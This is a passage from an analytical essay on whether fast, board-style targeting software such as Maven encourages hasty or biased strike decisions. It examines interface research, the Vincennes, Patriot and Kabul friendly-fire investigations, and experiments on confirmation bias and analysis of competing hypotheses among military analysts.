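Most of the problem is that a strike cannot be undone. Wilczynski and colleagues point out that the Macintosh trash can was really for "undeletion", since people could retrieve a file after throwing it away. Business software can let people act quickly because they can usually reverse their mistakes. Most moves on a target board are reversible too. Staff can presumably withdraw a nomination or send a card back a column, and a crew ordered to attack can still break off before it fires. But somewhere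 between "paired" and "complete", the moves become irreversible. If that step looks like the others, someone who has moved thirty cards that morning gets no cue to slow down. CSIS writes that a user who has selected a weapon "can order the strike", but does not say whether the order looks different from the clicks before it.

### One click, defaults and warnings

Researchers have studied these features for decades, but mostly with shoppers, web users and office workers, whose mistakes rarely kill anyone.

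In *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases*, Unal and Park (2023) estimated that customers who adopted an online retailer's one-click checkout increased their spending by more than a quarter. This suggests that removing steps makes people act more often, even when the steps take only seconds. It does not show that the customers chose badly, since they may have wanted what they bought.

Defaults have been studied more. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, pooled 58 studies and found that people were considerably more likely to choose an option when it was preselected. The effect varied a lot, with several studies finding no significant effect and two finding that preselection made people less likely to choose the option. The effect tended to be stronger in consumer settings, so it may not apply as well to soldiers. But it was also stronger when people took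 the default as a recommendation, and a weapon labelled "top match" is a recommendation.

The usual protection against a hasty click is a confirmation box with the text "Are you sure?" It helps prevent slips, such as clicking on the wrong truck, but does much less against mistaken beliefs, because an officer who thinks a grain lorry is a launcher is already sure of the target. The box also becomes less effective with repeated use. Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, argued in *The Humane Interface* (2000) that users soon make a routine confirmation part of the same habit as the action it was supposed to check. Raskin's remedy was to let people undo the action, but a strike cannot be undone.

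Experiments support the idea that people stop reading what they see often. *Trained to Accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports an experiment that varied the wording and buttons of a consent box for 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were more likely to consent when the box resembled a software licence agreement, apparently because they had clicked through so many. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson et al., 2015) reports brain scans of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and continued to fall after that. Scans show attention rather than behaviour, but *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) found that phone users heeded warnings less and less over three weeks, though the decline was slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

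People do not ignore all warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in two web browsers. Firefox users clicked through about a tenth of the warnings about malicious sites, while Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about insecure connections. A warning's design and subject evidently affect whether people heed it, and the rate of false alarms probably does too.

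Medicine is a closer comparison, since doctors are trained professionals whose errors can kill. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of the alerts were of little use, so overriding them was often right. But a doctor used to dismissing useless alerts may dismiss a useful one, and high stakes do not seem to be enough to keep people reading them. Target Workbench's warnings about old intelligence could also be ignored if most cards carry one.

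Soldiers differ from web users in ways that could shift the result in either direction. They have training, legal duties and colleagues who may be watching the same screen. They may also see far more cards in a day than most people see security warnings, while someone waits for their answer.

### What the saved time buys

Maven's designers had a real problem to solve. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that analysts used to switch between eight disconnected screens in a "broken workflow of PowerPoint slides". The technology publication Pirate Wires adds whiteboards, paper, chat and email to the list. At the Palantir conference, Stanley said Maven replaced "eight or nine" systems, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) quotes a later version, "six, eight, ten". Whatever the exact number, anyone copying a coordinate from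 one system to another may get it wrong, and Probasco describes the manual process as full of opportunities for such errors.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and about 3% analysing it. His figures were an informal estimate, but even spending 80% of their time gathering data would have been a poor use of people whose skill is interpreting images.

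In exercises, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff, Probasco reported in 2024. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates the achievement to 2022. Joe O'Callaghan, the Army colonel who led the work, also reported that AI had cut some exercise decisions from as much as five hours to one and had improved accuracy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*. The comparison with 2003 measures efficiency and leaves out how many wrong targets each cell caught, and the soldiers in the exercises were firing at practice targets.

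Probasco reports that Army leaders want to go further, with firing units making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, or 24 seconds each if three people looked at every target. Nobody has yet shown that people can review targets well that quickly.

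The exercises also offer some evidence that people keep judging the software, rather than becoming passive, when the screen is easy to use. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and got the developers to improve it. Operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. However, a general drop in reliability is easier to notice than a single wrong label from a program that is otherwise working well.

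Critics think that ease of use shifts attention from judging a target to moving it through the workflow. Bivens, in *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, argues that Maven takes over mental work so that people can kill faster. Nilza Amaral, a Chatham House researcher quoted by Klare, worries that approval could become "a mere formality". Both are predictions about behaviour, unsupported by measurements.

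Humane Work's *Blood Tech*, an essay by a Kanban teacher about the shock of finding a Kanban board in a weapons platform, makes a more specific objection. The teacher explains that the board is supposed to depersonalise problems by moving "blame, anxiety, and moral judgment" off people and onto the work. This helps in an office, because colleagues can discuss a late card without attacking the person responsible for it. On a target board, it is close to what Cummings feared from the moral buffer. The law requires the officer to make the judgement that the board is designed to shift away from people.

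Stanley's approach to design gives the critics some support. In the same talk, Stanley listed nine questions to ask before introducing AI into a decision. They cover which part of the process the software will speed up, how far it will reduce human input and how to measure success. None of them covers how a user would find out that a recommendation was wrong, though a careful designer could include that under measuring success.

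The designers and the critics could both be right, because a staff can use the time it saves in two ways. Suppose that a target used to take 97 minutes of gathering data and 3 minutes of analysis, in line with Cukor's estimate, and that software halves the gathering time. A staff that handles the same number of targets can now spend 51.5 minutes analysing each one. A staff that sticks to 3 minutes of analysis can handle nearly twice as many targets, without judging any of them better. Commanders choose how to use the time, but the board shows how many cards have reached the last column and not how long anyone looked at them. The pace of the Iran campaign, in which US forces used Maven to help strike more than 13,000 targets, suggests that commanders have used at least part of the saved time to handle more targets.

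CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no experiment comparing the quality of decisions. The studies of shoppers, web users and doctors did not test whether their findings apply to targeting, and neither Stanley's testimony nor Probasco's account of the exercises reports such a test.

Researchers could test the interface's effect directly by giving two groups of trained officers the same set of targets, some with labels known to be wrong. One group would review them on a board with one-click nomination and ranked weapons, and the other would review the same evidence in a plain file. Both groups would need the same amount of time per target, so that differences in time didn't affect the result. If the board's users caught as many wrong labels as the other group and rejected no more correctly labelled targets, the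 critics' objection would be moral rather than practical. A Scarlet Dragon exercise would be a good place to try this, because the organisers know what every practice target really is.

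## What accident investigations found at the operator's screen

In war, unlike in an exercise, people may learn what a target was only after a disaster, when investigators compare the recorded data with what the crew believed. They did this after a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, and a US drone killed a family in Kabul in 2021. Software misclassified the target only in the Patriot cases, so automation bias can explain at most some of these incidents.

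### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars, computers and displays that could track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. Seven minutes after takeoff, the ship shot the airliner down, killing about 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and testimony.

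| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft appears 47 nautical miles away | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, at about 6,200 feet | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles away, at 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it intends to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
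| 06:52 | 20 miles away, at about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles away, at about 11,200 feet | Late in this minute, a petty officer starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles away, at 12,950 feet and climbing | The ship fires two missiles |

Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft as a possible threat. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the investigation, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

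The ship's four large screens mapped ships and aircraft as symbols, but they could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on a smaller text display at each console, along with speed, range and bearing. Rogers had his large screen on the gunboats, and he usually left the small display to his operators because they were better trained to read it. He therefore learned the aircraft's altitude from spoken reports.

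The F-14 report came from a different device, the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which queries an aircraft by radio and reads the code it sends back. The airliner sent a civilian code throughout, but the supervisor saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. According to Fogarty, the supervisor had selected the airliner as it took off, but the device kept querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code that the supervisor attributed to the airliner. Another crew member then tagged the airliner "F-14" on the large screen, where this mistaken inference appeared beside radar data.

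### Did the display mislead the crew, or did the crew ignore it?

Cummings blames the display, which did not show the rate of altitude change. Controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate it themselves during combat. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, blame the crew's handling of good data. They say Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, whose service had taught them to favour human judgement over the system's output, did not register this.

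The investigation gives Cummings considerable support. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted it to look at adding an "ascending" or "descending" label. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, reports that an engineer named Matt Jaffe had already argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s at RCA, the company that built Aegis. Jaffe lost the argument, and recalled that the Navy discussed the software's written requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours.

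A missing trend indicator makes a climb easier to overlook, but it does not explain why people reported a descent. One operator remembered the aircraft at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away and at 7,800 feet when it was 10 miles away. The tapes show 8,400 and 12,950 feet at those distances. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer had read out the range, which was falling, and listeners took it for altitude, or that he had mixed up the two numbers on his readout. An arrow beside the altitude might have prevented the second mistake, but probably not the first.

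Kahn and colleagues overstate how much information Aegis, the ship's computer system, had about the aircraft, although Fogarty did think Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on that system. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Its data showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, but military aircraft could send that code too, and the crew had labeled the aircraft an assumed enemy.

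The officer advising Rogers on air threats seems to have erred more by trusting colleagues too much than by distrusting a machine. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, not to data. He passed on the report of a descent without checking the readout in front of him. Crist thought that a quick look would have exposed the error immediately. A single number does not show a direction, as Cummings later pointed out, but a reading above 12,000 feet would have been hard to reconcile with a fall from 11,000.

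The IFF device was more important than either reading suggests. An operator could select an aircraft on the screen while the device was still querying a different location. This error probably led to the mistaken report of an F-14. To prevent it, Fogarty recommended investigating how to make the query follow the selected aircraft.

Better information might not have prevented the missile launch. Crowe thought Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft in much the same way as an F-14. The two most senior officers to comment on the altitude error disagreed about how much it mattered. Crowe thought an attacker could still have struck from 13,000 feet, while Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

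### Fitting the data to an expected attack

The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They drew on the idea of "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an event unconsciously distort or discard information that does not fit. This is close to confirmation bias, which psychologists have also tested in the laboratory.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one around the 4 July holiday, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the ship was already in a gunfight. Once the supervisor reported an F-14, ambiguous facts could look like confirmation. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, but an airline pilot busy with take-off was probably not listening to the distress frequency. It was three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor, which was 20 miles wide. The ship detected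 no fighter radar, but an F-14 could fly with its radar off. By the end, the petty officer was using every gap on the voice circuit to repeat that the aircraft was descending. Three others supported him, though Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that view independently.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit this account well. Rogers's air adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter. The crew also looked for contrary evidence. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a sailor checking the airline schedule and failing to find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the plane was 27 minutes late. Making the schedule clearer and the screen better lit might have helped more than reducing the sailor's bias.

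Crew members on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, thought the same aircraft was a commercial flight, and their captain judged it no threat. Scenario fulfilment would predict this, since Sides was not in the gunfight. But the captain made that judgement partly because the aircraft was not heading for Sides, so comparing the two ships does not isolate the effect of expectation.

*Machine Failing* reports that later researchers put more weight on information overload and unwieldy displays than on collective bias. In one reconstruction, by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, the system first gave the airliner the number 4474, then changed it to 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the airliner by its old number would have received an accurate report of the Navy aircraft's descent.

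Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred. He reasoned that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out the reuse of 4474. His timeline also shows an operator selecting track 4474, by then 110 miles away, about two minutes before the launch. If Dotterway is right, expectation explains much less of the crew's error, because some of them had an accurate reading of a descent.

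### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a US fighter pilot fired on a Patriot battery.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot crew's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew queried it by IFF, got no reply and fired. They had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Cummings gives ten seconds for overruling the computer. The two figures may measure different things, but the British board is the better source for this case because it had witness statements from both countries.

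The F/A-18 was returning to its carrier on 2 April when a Patriot battery reported it as an Iraqi missile. A command centre agreed, and then a second battery detected the same "missile" and concluded that it was the target. The three sets of operators were hearing from one another, and each group's report made the others more confident, according to the Central Command summary quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

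Four kinds of failure contributed to these shootdowns, and each calls for a different remedy.

The software's classification was wrong in both cases. The British board thought its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which covered the many types available worldwide, should have been much tighter, based on what Iraq was known to have. In the F/A-18 case, radar interference produced a false missile track, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an Army psychologist's account of more than 35 years' work with the system.

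Even with a very accurate classifier, a large share of the alarms in this war would have been false. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Software that mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. When the false track appeared on 2 April, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic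 mode, and the first available launcher fired. According to the Central Command summary, however, the centre ordered the launch.

If Hawley is right, the officer approved a strike by accident, because the same order meant "get ready" in one mode and "fire" in the other, and the officer had forgotten or never known which mode the system was in. More scepticism about the track might have helped, but so would an interface in which preparing a shot could not authorise it. Confusion over the mode does not seem to explain the loss of the Tornado, since the British summary describes the crew launching the missile themselves.

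**Training.** The British board found that the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Crews had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their automation bias came from their training. US investigators found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

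Public evidence is scarcest on the displays. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that an Army general worried about crews' "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed. The Defense Science Board listed displays among the features that suited the war poorly and recommended changing them, but its full report is classified and its public summary identifies no particular flaw. In the Tornado case, missing information may have been a larger problem than the display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through another battery and saw little of the surrounding air traffic.

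As recently as December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down a US Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, as New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recounts.

### The Kabul strike

People misidentify targets even when no software is involved. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons.

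The drone strike of 29 August 2021 came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. The strike cell, the team that watches drone video and directs attacks, had intelligence about another imminent attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. The cell picked out one Corolla and followed it for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US-based aid organisation. The cell saw people load containers into the car and thought they were explosives, but reporters later found they had held water. When Ahmadi reached home, the cell fired a missile into the courtyard, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

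Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, presented a review of the strike that November. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The cell started from the belief that this was the attacker's car and interpreted what followed to fit that belief. Ahmadi's stops and the loading of containers were as consistent with a working day as with an attack, so they were weak evidence of an attack. Said also found that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, though a viewer would have had to be looking for one to notice.

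The cell had far more time than Rogers did, although it faced real pressure at the end. Eight hours of footage gave it more to interpret, but apparently no test that could have proved it wrong. Finding out who occupied the buildings where Ahmadi stopped might have been such a test.

A program that matched each of the car's stops against a list of aid organisations' offices might have revealed a possible link to one hours before the strike, if the list was complete. A program that marked every person near the car might have detected the child, although an alert two minutes before launch would have left little time to act. But software set to find a white Corolla would also have flagged this one, and a box around the car with a confidence score could have made the cell surer of its mistake. The benefit would have depended on whether the software added evidence from outside the video or only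 described the same video again.

Said recommended measures to counter confirmation bias in strike cells, including a "red team" whose job is to argue against the working assumption. The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 called for measures against cognitive bias in targeting across the armed forces, and a department-wide instruction on civilian harm followed in December 2023. A red team is a sensible idea, but it would need information beyond the strike cell's own video.

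In 2025, the Pentagon moved to close the policy office and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which had been carrying out the plan. Congress had written the centre into law, which makes it harder to abolish but does not guarantee it staff or influence. Much of the work on bias may not have survived.

### What investigations miss

Investigators study the cases that went wrong. Trust in automation helped to kill the Tornado's crew, but it also helped other Patriot crews engage nine ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, and 125 of those aircraft were Iranian military while two were commercial. These figures make the crew's expectation look more reasonable, although ships challenge the aircraft they already suspect. No board examined how the displays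 had contributed to the encounters that ended peacefully.

Hindsight also makes the right answer seem more obvious than it was. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considers a clear example of hindsight bias. Central Command ultimately said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Evidence collected before an accident is less prone to this bias. *Machine Failing* points to a report on Aegis by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The auditors had finished their interviews months before the airliner was shot down, and they had already found that crews could guess the direction and timing of the threats in tests.

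Military accident investigations are likely to find more fault with operators than with designers, whoever was more responsible. Military officers usually staff the boards, and they have reasons to avoid blaming the senior officials who bought the equipment. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to Rogers, the captain, in the 153 pages of the Vincennes report and none to RCA, which developed the ship's Aegis combat system.

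The most serious limit of this evidence is that several causes act together. The British board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and Ivor Caplin, the defence minister who presented its findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. A working IFF reply would have saved the aircraft. Tighter classification criteria, a short delay or a fuller picture of the air traffic might have saved it too. Some of the factors overlap. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF, but if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole transponder, as the board suspected, loading them might have made no difference.

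A designer can use a list of this kind to decide which features deserve attention, but not to estimate how many lives a better screen would save. Nobody can repeat the events of 3 July 1988 with an arrow beside the altitude to measure how often the crew would still fire.

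## Experiments on confirmation bias in military judgement

Researchers can, however, give the same stream of reports to many officers and compare their conclusions. In a 1991 talk, printed in Collyer's *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (1992), the psychologist Martin Tolcott said that the Vincennes shootdown had helped to prompt a new US Navy research programme on tactical decisions under stress. By then, Tolcott had tested confirmation bias in Army intelligence analysts.

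Confirmation bias covers several habits, which experiments have to measure in different ways. Suppose an analyst believes that a truck is a rocket launcher. In biased search, the analyst selects evidence that supports this belief, for example by asking only for footage of nearby firing positions. In biased reading, the analyst takes ambiguous evidence as support, for example by seeing a tarpaulin as camouflage. In underweighting, the analyst gives too little weight to later contrary evidence, for example by accepting that footage of grain sacks counts against a launcher but hardly lowering the estimated probability that the truck is one.

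*What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who use AI to diagnose their own symptoms, follows an older review in counting biased memory as part of confirmation bias. The military experiments were not designed to measure it.

### Predicting where an enemy will attack

In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (1989), Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner gave Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the procedure. Working in pairs, the analysts chose the most likely of three routes for an enemy attack and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three batches of 15 reports and gave a new estimate after each. In every batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. At the end, the analysts rated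 each of the 45 reports from −2 to +2 for how far it contradicted or supported their preferred route.

The analysts were generally confident in whichever route they had chosen, and their confidence tended to grow. They gave supportive reports significantly more weight than contrary ones. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but they often treated contrary reports as neutral and sometimes as deliberate deception by the enemy. Suspecting deception was reasonable, since armies do plant false signs, but the enemy could equally have planted the reports that matched an analyst's first guess.

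The rise in confidence is weaker evidence of bias than the ratings are, because some of it could have been sound reasoning. Suppose a pair of analysts starts with 50% on one route, 30% on another and 20% on the third. Reports that support the two leading routes equally should push the third towards zero, so a perfectly consistent pair would end up with about 62% on its first choice. Analysts who favoured the other leading route should also become more confident in it after reading the same reports.

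In a later talk, Tolcott put more emphasis on biased reading, describing an "overwhelming tendency" to regard new information as confirming the first judgement, as if the analysts had formed a model of the enemy's plan and distorted the reports to fit it. This is hard to reconcile with the 1989 finding that the analysts usually recognised contrary reports. Both could be true if they mostly distorted the neutral reports, which made up three-fifths of the total.

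### The explosion on the USS Iowa

Fifteen years later, Cheikes and colleagues could find no other experiment on confirmation bias in a complex analysis, so they ran one. Their 24 participants worked for a large research corporation, and half had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of 9.5 years. They had to explain a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. A crewman might have rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction might have caused a spark, or the gun captain might have planted a device. Nobody has conclusively established the cause.

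Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among the three explanations after each batch. They also rated every piece of evidence against every explanation on Tolcott's scale. Because the researchers had rated the evidence beforehand, they could distinguish participants who interpreted contrary evidence as supportive from those who only gave it less weight.

Reversals were rare (14 in 984 ratings). Participants more often saw meaning in evidence that the researchers considered irrelevant to an explanation (247 times in 3,336), and they usually took it as support. After the first batch, they took it as support in 69% of such misreadings for the explanation they favoured and 61% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants seem to have been too ready to see support for any explanation, which is a different fault from confirmation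 bias.

Underweighting was much clearer. The more confident participants were in an explanation, the more strongly they rated the next batch of evidence as supporting it. The correlation was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so prior confidence accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in ratings. This is a moderate effect, much weaker than if people had ignored whatever evidence they disliked. When the researchers included the reversed ratings and the evidence they thought irrelevant, the correlation was 0.47 among people without analysis experience and 0.23 among experienced analysts.

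These correlations do not show that earlier beliefs changed how people weighed later evidence. Someone who knows naval guns might find evidence about ramming persuasive in every batch, and so report high confidence and give high ratings without any bias. The experiment could not rule this out because participants formed their own first beliefs. Giving participants the same evidence in different orders avoids this problem.

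### Evidence order at a Patriot console

Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested whether the order of information affected the judgement of Patriot air defence officers, using the Army's Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the officers identified aircraft differently and took different actions against them when the same information arrived in a different order. The order of evidence can therefore affect whether trained people fire, at least in a simulator. The Army had evidence of this years before Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft.

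The officers' errors did not always favour their first impression. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, explains the theory behind the experiments, which the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth developed. According to the theory, people who update their estimate after each piece of evidence adjust their current belief, and the same contrary evidence reduces a strong belief more than a weak one.

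Suppose an officer is 50% sure that an aircraft is hostile. Each piece of evidence that it is hostile closes 40% of the gap between the officer's estimate and 100%, and each piece of contrary evidence reduces the estimate by 40%. If the supporting evidence comes first, the estimate rises to 70% and then falls to 42%. If the contrary evidence comes first, the estimate falls to 30% and then rises to 58%. An officer who fires at any aircraft that is more likely than not to be hostile would fire only in the second case, even though the evidence is the same. Psychologists call this a recency effect, because the latest evidence has the most influence. Underweighting later evidence produces a primacy effect, in which the earliest evidence has the most influence.

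Adelman reports in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* that Patriot officers showed both effects, whether working alone or in two-person teams. The result depended on whether they could explain away the latest information. If an aircraft that seemed to be attacking turned aside, for instance, an officer might decide it was dodging and still consider it hostile. If no such explanation was available, the latest information dominated. Explaining information away is biased reading, which was hard to find in the Iowa experiment, so the habit may depend on how easily a situation allows such explanations.

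A designer therefore can't rely on always showing contrary evidence last to protect officers from confirmation bias. That order would work when the evidence was hard to dismiss, but might do little when officers could easily explain it away.

Cheikes and colleagues suggest that the amount of evidence matters too. Most experiments on the order of evidence used very little of it, sometimes only two critical items, and tended to find recency effects. The files in the analysts' experiments had 45 or 60 items. If the amount of evidence explains the difference in results, an engagement authority who reads a short summary may be misled most by the last item, while a team that has followed a car all day, as in Kabul, may be misled most by its first idea. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

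### Who chooses the evidence

The evidence on biased search is mixed. Tolcott and colleagues found that analysts sought confirming evidence. But in a related experiment that Tolcott described in the 1991 talk, analysts who chose which items to get information about paid more attention to contrary evidence than analysts who received information passively. Choosing may make people think about what they need to know, even if their choices are slanted.

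That finding matters for targeting screens because ranked lists and automatic summaries give analysts information they would otherwise have to look for themselves. It would be a mistake to rely on it too heavily, though, because analysts can pay attention to a contrary report without giving it the right weight.

*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) found no sign of biased search among 191 law students. The students read about a suspect and then chose what else to ask. They chose significantly more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate them. Law students learn to look for doubt, so military analysts under pressure to find targets might behave differently.

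### Putting competing explanations side by side

Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, designed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to counter the bias. The analyst draws a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. A table for the truck might look like this:

| Evidence | Rocket launcher | Grain lorry |
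|---|---|---|
| Parked beside a warehouse | Fits | Fits |
| Long object on the roof | Fits | Fits, if it is a ladder |
| Same trip every week | Fits, if it is a supply run | Fits |
| Sacks unloaded at the warehouse | Does not fit | Fits |

An analyst who reads only the launcher column sees three items in favour and one against. Reading across the rows shows that the three favourable items also fit a grain lorry, so they do little to distinguish the two, and the case depends on the sacks. Analysts can easily miss this without a table. *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* describes how people might use an image that supports two hypotheses to raise their estimate of the preferred one and neglect the other. The table also means analysts don't have to remember every item.

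Under Heuer's rule, the analyst picks the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in favour. This guards against collecting support for a favourite, but a vague explanation such as "some other kind of vehicle" would often win because it fits nearly all the evidence. Dhami et al. (2019) also note that the method is unclear about how to select the hypotheses. If software supplies them and omits "grain lorry", the analyst can't detect the mistake from the table.

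Half the participants in the Iowa experiment used Heuer's table as they read. Among people without analysis experience, the correlation between prior confidence and later ratings was 0.19 with the table and 0.77 without it. This difference is large, but one group had only seven people and the other five. Among experienced analysts, the correlation was 0.30 with the table and 0.18 without it, a difference that is unreliable and in the wrong direction. The table therefore failed to help the analysts Heuer designed it for, although they also had less bias to remove.

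The researchers had also arranged the evidence so that friction, which looked weakest early on, was the best-supported explanation by the end. On average, neither group came to favour it. Table users raised it from 23 to 32 points out of 100, while the others lowered it slightly, but responses within the groups varied so much that the difference could easily have been due to chance. Some participants also disagreed with the researchers about how strong the evidence was, so their failure to switch was not necessarily an error.

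Dhami and colleagues review a later trial with 50 intelligence analysts, 25 of whom were trained in Heuer's method. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the rest, and their reasoning was less consistent. However, 80% of the untrained analysts drew up a similar table anyway, so the trial is better evidence about Heuer's training and rules than about whether a table is better than plain text.

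Dhami and colleagues tested the layout on 161 university staff and students, whose average age was 20. Each task had two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence, and the participants were told which items fitted which hypothesis. The researchers chose the items so that counting only supportive evidence would favour one hypothesis, while also counting contrary evidence would favour the other. Heuer's table reduced the bias no better than paragraphs of text did. Turning the table on its side, with a row for each hypothesis, made people significantly less likely to show the bias.

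The sideways table may work because people can read along one row and add up the evidence for one hypothesis before going on to the next. Heuer argued for almost the reverse, that people should take one piece of evidence and compare it across the hypotheses. If a change this small can determine whether a display helps, the advice to "show the alternatives" gives designers little guidance.

**Graphical displays.** In *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, Cook and Smallman (2008) had naval trainee analysts and reservists select evidence from cases with a balance of supportive and contrary items. Participants favoured supportive evidence, but less so when a graphical layout showed how each item related to the hypothesis than when they worked from text. The experiment measured biased search among evidence already on the screen. The result is encouraging for designers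 because the layout helped without requiring the eight steps of Heuer's full method.

Tolcott's talk describes another display that reduced the bias, which explicitly showed how uncertain the locations of enemy units were. A short briefing on biases in judgement also reduced it.

### Analysts who did not show the bias

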